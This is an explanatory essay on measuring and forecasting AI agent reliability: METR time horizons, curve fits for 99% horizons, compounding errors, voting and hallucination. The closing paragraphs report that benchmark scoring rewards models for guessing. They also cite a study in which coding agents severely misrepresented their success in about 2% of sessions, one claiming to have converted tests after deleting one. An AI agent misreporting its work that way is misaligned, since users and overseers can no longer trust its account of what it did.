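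Lewis points out that a model's horizon is roughly ten to the power of a constant times its total score on METR's tasks, so steady gains in score produce exponential growth in horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows nearly steady growth over the same years, and he considers its chart and the horizon chart essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains the connection in terms of errors. When a long task has many steps that must all go right, halving the chance of an error at each step roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, so a drop in the error rate that looks small can greatly lengthen the horizon.

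Lewis is right that the chart cannot show that agents become twice as capable every few months, or even what that would mean. It also can't show whether AI progress in general is accelerating. But many forecasts don't depend on either claim. If the past relation between dates and task lengths continues, a forecaster can use it to estimate when agents will complete a certain kind of three-day task, without any theory of intelligence.

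### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but it often rests on only a few attempts. For about 29% of the tasks, it is an expert's estimate instead of a measured average. Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, but only 286 succeeded, and they left the failures out of the average.

ErnestScribbler, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

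If the human time for every task were doubled, every model's horizon would double too, and the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. Even a large error of this kind therefore has a limited effect on forecast dates. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error would shift them by about four months.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. METR's estimates for the tasks it could not time could also introduce such an error, in either direction. These errors matter more for the newest models, whose horizons depend most on long tasks.

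### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each one is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a program can score. METR also made sure that at least one person had completed each task in the original collection, so none was impossible.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources were limited, whether the situation was novel and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they had improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of relying on the automatic score.

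How long a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Most of METR's human times come from people who, like the contractors, lack that familiarity. A repair that an experienced employee makes in 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of anywhere from 100 minutes to six hours on METR's scale. An employer who takes "six hours" to mean six hours of an experienced employee's work will expect far too much of an agent.

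Horizons also vary between kinds of work. When METR looked beyond software, it found similar exponential growth but very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Using ordinary computer programs through their windows and menus is one area where agents have been weak. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets agents 108 such tasks and had two people estimate how long each would take. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed:

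- 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes
- 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes
- 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes
- 5% of those between 137 and 163 minutes
- none of the 17 longer ones

Its 50% horizon for this work was evidently shorter than most tasks in the test, while METR was measuring horizons of many hours on software. Strict scoring explains part of the gap, since an agent had to satisfy every checkpoint to complete a task. Even so, a company that wants an agent to operate its accounting program should not rely on a horizon measured on code.

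### Work that a program can check

A likely reason for such differences is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This works well for mathematics and programming, because a computer can easily check an answer or run a test thousands of times. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

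Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of progress on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to earlier results and compared how well they predicted the following six months. Every measure except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best explanation was that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with more reinforcement learning.

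All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. Lewis adds that the capabilities index and the horizon could share a measurement artefact, in which case they would not confirm each other.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, even though a computer can check its answers too. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained for those conditions. If so, the acceleration depends on what companies train for, and ease of checking is only one of the things that make a task suitable for training. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to reveal a change.

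METR tested judgment directly in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

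These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not how fast they are improving at it. Scores of zero in particular can't show a trend, because a model that comes close to a useful design scores the same as one that writes nonsense.

A forecast depends more on the rate of improvement than on the present gap. Suppose the horizon for judgment-based work is 30 times shorter than the one for checkable work. If both double every 3.6 months, judgment-based work stays 4.9 doublings, or about a year and a half, behind. If its horizon doubles half as often, the gap will grow from 30-fold to nearly a thousandfold in three years.

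The evidence is mixed on whether agents will keep lagging on messy tasks. Agents improved at similar rates on tidy and messy tasks up to early 2025, and METR found similar growth in other fields. Agents' results on freelance projects have also improved quickly. These findings suggest that the lag is more likely to be temporary than permanent. But even METR's messy tasks were scored automatically, and the older data may understate a gap between tidy and messy tasks that has grown as companies have put more effort into reinforcement learning.

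### Inside OpenAI and Google

Some AI companies now publish figures on how well agents do their researchers' work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), covers how agents speed up its research and where they remain uneven.

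Two months earlier, in a report with the same main title, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, because the first is a success rate for tasks of a few hours and the second is a claim that the system can do some much longer ones. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Similarly, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds that agents are automating some parts of AI research but that the whole process is not speeding up significantly.

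The writer Ramez Naam thinks the companies' figures discredit METR's chart as a guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with those expected from METR's trend. METR had not measured the newest models, so he converts those models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons.

| Expected 80% horizon, from | Compared with OpenAI's internal figure | Compared with Google's internal figure |
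|---|---|---|
| The same model's index score | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| The index's frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The second row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure fits reasonably well with the 46% success rate. If its agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% of the time on a task of just under three hours, the type of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is about 11 times the 80% horizon, a wider gap than for most models in METR's data, so OpenAI's agents seem to fail fairly often even on short tasks.

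The larger ratios are misleading because they compare the most advanced model from any company with what OpenAI and Google achieve using their own. Naam mentions the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. But such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

Another objection is that the capabilities index is a poor basis for the comparison, but it seems to have worked tolerably here. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours. METR's own approach would give a range that includes this figure, roughly three to eight hours, if GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is five to 14 times shorter.

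Naam also lists a stronger objection, that some of the delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that does not exist, or for an improvement that nobody could make. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of tasks are like this. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If its 80% horizon on possible tasks is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, its 94% horizon is 25 times shorter. The impossible tasks would therefore reduce its measured 80% horizon by four fifths, but its 50% horizon by only about a third.

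The choice of whom to time could matter as much. If OpenAI measures its tasks by how long its own researchers would take, a task that takes them 12 minutes may take an outside contractor one to three and a half hours, judging by the people who repaired METR's software. That difference alone would shrink the ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7. Together with a modest share of impossible tasks, it could explain the entire gap even if METR's measurements are correct.

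Calling the chart "wrong" is therefore too strong, but Naam's practical point still holds. Employees hand over unclear and impossible tasks, and they compare an agent's work with what they could have done themselves. For a manager deciding what to delegate, the 12-minute figure is probably more useful than the six-hour one.

His claim about growth could be more damaging to forecasts. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. A difference in who times the tasks or a constant share of impossible tasks would change the level of the internal horizon but not its growth. Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks did not stay the same. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work and succeeding at it more often. If researchers respond to a better agent by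 giving it harder tasks of the same length, its internal horizon will grow more slowly than its ability. A company could check for this by giving every new model the same sample of real requests, including the vague ones.

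## Estimating performance at 99% from data at 50%

METR reports time horizons only for success rates up to 80%. Anyone who needs the horizon at 99% has to estimate it from the lower success rates, using an assumption about how failures build up over a long task.

### Compounding errors

The simplest assumption is that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting n steps right in a row is then p^n. At 99% per step, this is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this well-known argument against language models in a March 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes its output one piece at a time, each depending on what came before.)

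*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) states two assumptions behind this formula: that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task.

The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But if checking also leads the agent to "correct" 1% of its good steps into bad ones, the chance falls to 33%, which is lower than with no checking at all.

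The same formula can also support optimism. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

steps = ln s ÷ ln p

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps for a model with 99% accuracy per step and 693 for one with 99.9%. On a test of single questions, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher, but it can do tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

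### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding argument to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks in minutes of human time instead of steps and assumed that the agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, never changes. If t is the length of the task and T50 the agent's 50% horizon,

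success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ T50)

The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour task but only a 25% chance of completing two in a row. Dividing a 16-hour task into two eight-hour ones therefore doesn't give the agent a 50% chance of finishing it.

The horizon for any other success rate q follows from the 50% one:

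Tq = T50 × ln q ÷ ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. Ord used the seven-month doubling time of early 2025 and concluded that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and that each further nine would add another two years. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, each further nine adds one year.

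Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and found it fitted about as well as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others. He did not test the fit formally, and asked for someone to do so. There were signs that the curve was too simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15. The results for the people METR timed were much further from the curve. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but at that length they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

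### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number to Ord's formula:

success rate = 0.5^((t ÷ T50)^k)

The added number k, called the shape, describes how the hazard rate changes as the task gets longer. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it did for the cars in the Thousand Miles Trial, which dropped out faster in the second half. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer something has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment.

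Hamilton (2026) found a k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. Bigger and better models had much lower hazard rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

Within two weeks, Ord changed his mind and accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life. k was clearly below 1 for every model, which convinced him. A better fit alone would not have, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Agents do better than his earlier formula predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, so their 99% horizons are probably shorter than he had thought.

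A falling hazard rate may mean that agents recover from their mistakes, which is roughly what Hamilton suggests, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. METR's data record whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so the hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the other half. Out of 100 attempts, 25 (25%) fail in the first hour. In the second hour 12.5 of the remaining 75 fail (17%), and in the third 6.25 of the remaining 62.5 (10%). The rate falls because the hard tasks drop out first, although no attempt has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, both for tasks of different difficulty and for people of different ability. Part of the difference between humans and models may arise because METR pooled many people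 into one human curve, while each model has its own.

### A worked example

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic. Hamilton compared it with the Weibull and found that each fitted seven of the 14 models better. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) left out groups of related tasks when fitting each curve, then checked how well the curve predicted them. The two again did about equally well. They are nearly identical between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the data are, but diverge outside that range. According to Ord, the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of that under the log-logistic. For the 99.9% horizon, Hamilton estimates about a hundredfold difference.

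Most of that disagreement probably comes from how steeply each fit falls and not from the type of curve. This is easier to see if R stands for how many times shorter the 80% horizon is than the 50% one. The 99% horizon is then shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of

- R^3.3 on a log-logistic curve
- R^3.7 on a Weibull curve

For an R of five, which is typical of METR's estimates, these factors are about 210 and 410, so two curves that agree at 50% and 80% differ only by about a factor of two at 99%. R matters far more, since doubling it makes the 99% horizon at least ten times shorter.

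The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The last column assumes that all its horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Months until the 99% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 22 |
| Log-logistic, R = 5 | 2 hours | 2.9 minutes | 28 |
| Weibull, R = 5 (k = 0.70) | 2 hours | 88 seconds | 31 |
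| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds | 37 |

For example, the last row comes from

10 hours × (ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5)^(1/0.6) ≈ 31 seconds

which has to double 10.2 times to reach 10 hours, and 10.2 × 3.6 ≈ 37 months.

Estimates of today's 99% horizon differ by a factor of 17, but the resulting dates differ by only 15 months, because exponential growth covers a factor of 17 in about four doublings. The middle rows deserve the most weight because they match the usual gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons. If the 50% horizon is already about 40 hours, as the latest reports suggest, the 99% horizons in the table should be four times longer and the dates about seven months sooner. The doubling time matters at least as much as the curve. If it went back to seven months, the first and last rows would become 43 and 71 months.

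### Whether the curve keeps its shape

The last column also assumes that every horizon grows at the same rate. The web version of Ord's first essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), explains what this requires. If developers halve the hazard rate at every point in a task, the whole curve stretches and every horizon doubles, whatever the curve's shape. If they mainly removed failures late in long tasks, the 50% horizon would grow but the 99% horizon would hardly move.

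There is fairly good evidence that the curve has stretched evenly so far. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Hamilton saw no trend in k. In METR's March comparison, predictions were most accurate when all models shared a single slope. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on a wider set of tests, where a shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope could predict better even if the true slopes differ, because a separate slope for each model is hard to estimate and adds noise. But if newer models had become much less dependable on short tasks relative to long ones, separate slopes should have predicted better.

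Claude Opus 4.6 looked like an exception, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon about a tenth as long. One possible explanation, from METR's March note, is that the human times are inaccurate, which tends to lengthen the 50% horizon of the best models and shorten the 80% horizon of all models. METR estimated the effect by deliberately adding more errors to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six, which is close to normal. METR warns against relying on these figures, but they weaken the case that the two horizons are diverging.

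None of this evidence comes from a success rate of 99%. METR expects the trend at 99% to be similar because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar to each other, which is a reasonable guess. But the failures that remain at 99% could be different in kind from those developers have been removing, in which case the 99% horizon could grow more slowly.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR stops at 80% partly because the very short tasks that a 99% horizon requires are hard to design and to time people on. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that it would also need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, more than the 228 in its entire January collection.

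The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Errors in the recorded human times cause a similar problem. If a task takes a person an hour but is recorded as taking two minutes, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a trivial task. METR thinks about four in five of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time, so about one in five are off by more.

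Failures on very short tasks affect the published horizons too. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% later.

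Agents may also have a small chance of failing at any task, however short. METR tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, based loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. An agent with that ceiling can still have a 99% horizon, but it has no 99.9% horizon because it can't reach that success rate on even the shortest task. None of the curves in the table includes such a ceiling. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the Weibull and log-logistic curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000.

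Nguyen and Fithian found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for models. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the table's curves put the 99% horizon between two and 35 minutes, which is almost exactly the same range. A tiny change in the measured success rate could therefore move the 99% horizon from two minutes to 30. This makes the estimate even less certain than the table suggests, but it also means that an agent that reaches 99% on two-minute tasks may soon reach it on half-hour tasks.

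The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how badly such calculations can go wrong. It estimates the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one, and gets about 840,000 years for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's participants did. The author takes neither number literally, and points out that the estimated date of human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026.

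A 99% horizon doesn't measure human-level performance either. *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper* adds trend lines for 95% and 99%, but its creator notes in a discussion that people's accuracy on some of these tasks may be below 80%.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

METR's data don't show when an agent goes wrong, but experiments that follow models step by step can show this. Sinha and colleagues gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and no planning to do, so any failure was one of execution.

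Nearly all the models initially tested were close to perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step.

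The models became less accurate as they went on, and Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether the cause was the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. This is probably because language models are trained largely to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums tends to continue with another wrong sum.

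This hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton inferred from METR's data. The two findings are compatible, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide a rising rate within each one. The models also differed. When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before answering, the effect disappeared, even if every earlier answer was wrong. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and they seemed to work out each turn without using their earlier answers.

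Simpler remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this is possible only when the earlier turns no longer matter. Telling models to recheck their totals helped some of them at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

The team then asked how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy:

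| Model | Additions | Implied chance of an error per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single additions, which could hardly distinguish them, yet GPT-5 kept going 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

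These were the leading models of 2025, and any of them could have written a short program to add numbers from a list. It is harder to say how often agents doing real work are misled by their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts and judged that something similar had happened in a third to a half of failures on two simple tests and in about 20% of failures on GAIA, the harder set of assistant tasks also used in the Princeton study. They were looking for this pattern and had to use their own judgement, so these figures are rough.

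### A million moves without an error

If errors are rare and random, repetition can remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost never with many more. The team used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

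Their system does three things:

1. **It splits the task as finely as possible.** Each call to the model sees only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the position that results. No call sees a long history, so earlier confusion can't mislead it.

2. **It votes on every move.** The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

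3. **It throws away suspicious answers.** If an answer is unusually long or in the wrong format, the system discards it and asks again, because such answers are more often wrong.

If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is this number to the power of 1,048,575.

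| Lead required (k) | Solved if 1% of answers are wrong | Solved if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | more than 99.9% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 100 or 1,000 times rarer, so the required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason before answering. Their system made all one million moves correctly.

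This result refutes the claim that a model with a 0.1% error rate can never finish a very long task. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The team supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every move had one right answer, and the system could tell whether two answers matched. By contrast, two good drafts of a report will almost never match word for word, and people often can't list the steps of a task before starting it. The team's early experiments with models that split up problems themselves were promising, but they only involved multiplying large numbers, which is also easy to break into steps.

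Voting is affordable only if the task is split into very small pieces. If each call makes many moves, two calls seldom agree on all of them, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### Errors that voting can't remove

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose that at one step the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. With a required lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time. Adding votes therefore makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such step can ruin a million-step task.

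Even the puzzle had traces of this problem. In a preliminary test that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move was wrong both times. But in the full run, before the system discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. Discarding suspicious answers hardly changes the average error rate, so Meyerson and colleagues consider it important mainly because it reduces these shared errors.

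Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. They gave a small model, Gemma3 12B, as many votes per turn as would fit in the amount of text reasoning would have used. Its results barely improved, whereas reasoning helped far more. Without reasoning, the model probably kept making the same mistakes, which more votes wouldn't correct.

Shared errors seem to be common in current models. They account for about half of the shortfall on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, and for many of GPT-5's failures on METR's two-hour tasks. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and half of its failures are shared errors, perfect voting would raise its success rate to at most 95%.

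Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question or using several models, so that the voters make different mistakes. This should help when an odd phrasing causes the error, but it will help less when the models share a misconception or lack the same skill, as probably happened with the spatial question that most of Kelly and colleagues' models got wrong. A different kind of check, such as running the code or looking up the figure in a database, can catch an error that every model shares.

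## Judging whether a kind of failure can be fixed

Voting across repeated attempts removes mistakes that vary between them. Agents also fail because they lack a skill, invent facts, obey instructions planted by strangers or cheat, and each needs a different fix. Anyone who extrapolates an agent's overall failure rate is assuming that developers will keep finding fixes for every kind of failure.

### How fast testing removes faults

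Engineers have a rule for how quickly a machine improves when people do find the remedies. In 1964 J. T. Duane studied test records for complex aircraft accessories whose makers corrected faults as they appeared. He divided the number of failures so far by the hours of testing so far, and found that this cumulative failure rate fell roughly as a power of the test time:

cumulative failure rate = c × T^(−a)

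T is the accumulated test time, c is a constant, and a, the growth slope, measures how effective the testing is. NIST's *Duane plots* puts the slope between 0.3 and 0.6 for virtually all such programmes. The low end suggests an inexperienced team or many poorly understood failures, and the high end is about the best anyone achieves. Halving the failure rate multiplies the testing by 2^(1/a), and cutting it tenfold multiplies it by 10^(1/a):

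| Growth slope | Testing needed to halve the rate | Testing needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times as much | 2,150 times as much |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 46 times |

In one of NIST's examples, a machine failed eight times in 1,500 hours. The first two failures came within 76 hours, and the last two were 287 hours apart. The average over the whole test is one failure per 188 hours, but this includes the early period, when failures were more frequent. With the example's slope of 0.437, the average time between failures by the end of the test was 1,500 ÷ (8 × 0.563) ≈ 333 hours.

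Progress slows, as with self-driving cars, because the remaining faults are rare. Each one takes longer to find, and removing it helps less.

The rule holds only if people notice the failures, find their causes and remove them without creating new ones. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US military tests equipment, adds that reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use. If engineers fix the faults they find in cold weather and then test in hot weather, the failure rate may go up even though the machine has improved.

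Engineers also leave some faults alone because fixing them would be too expensive or infeasible. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of its jobs. Its developers can address the causes of four fifths of these failures, and each fix prevents 70% of the failures it targets. The failure rate then falls to 2% + 0.3 × 8% = 4.4%, and more testing won't lower it further unless someone finds better remedies. Duane's formula has no such floor, so long extrapolations from it can be too optimistic.

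Agents have nevertheless improved much faster than the formula suggests. If their hazard rate halves whenever their time horizon doubles, it has recently halved every 3.6 months. At a slope of 0.4, accumulated testing would have to grow about 320-fold a year to produce that decline, which is hard to believe. Most of the improvement probably came from replacing each model with a better-trained one, which can remove failures that nobody diagnosed.

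### Random slips

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated random errors from systematic ones by giving models the same tasks at least 30 times. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. On programming tasks, each automated check of the code is scored pass or fail. If a model passes a check with probability p, its error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p × (1 − p) is variance. The share of its error that comes from variance, and is therefore random, is p. If an agent fails every check a tenth of the time, 90% of its error is random, but if it always fails the same tenth of the checks, all of its error is systematic.

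In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, the random share of errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is only partly because hard questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more random, though about equally accurate. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

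Random errors can become rarer even as they make up a larger share of all errors. Suppose an old model gets 20% of tasks wrong, half of them randomly, and a new one gets 8% wrong, three quarters of them randomly. Random errors have fallen from 10% of tasks to 6%, and systematic errors from 10% to 2%. If real agents follow this pattern, random errors will keep getting rarer but will account for a larger share of failures on long jobs. The pattern fits the Princeton study, in which newer agents succeeded more often but were hardly more consistent.

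Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but didn't change the bias. An agent can use this remedy only when it can try again. For example, it can write a program five times and keep the best version, but it can't take back an email it has already sent.

### Missing skills

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. Language models receive text in chunks, such as "EEP", rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and reliably gets the right answer.

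Failures caused by missing skills have probably been the easiest to reduce, at least where a computer can check the result. A developer can give the model thousands of practice problems or a tool that does the job for it. The growth in time horizons on software tasks is the best evidence that this works. In late 2026 the remaining gaps are mostly in work that is harder to score, though models still misread simple pictures.

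### Confident invention

Models also state falsehoods that sound plausible, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace this to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts follow no pattern that the model could learn. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model can barely distinguish it from the 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument extends an earlier one in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*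 (2023).

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Nine of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a one in five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 76 on average if it guesses and 70 if it admits it doesn't know, so a developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to train it to guess.

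Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it must be before answering, and to deduct points for wrong answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, so guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the guessing model would score 76 − 24 × 9 = −140, while the honest one would still score 70.

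Agents face the same incentive. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench, an agent that reports it can't fix a bug scores zero, just like one that submits a broken repair. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

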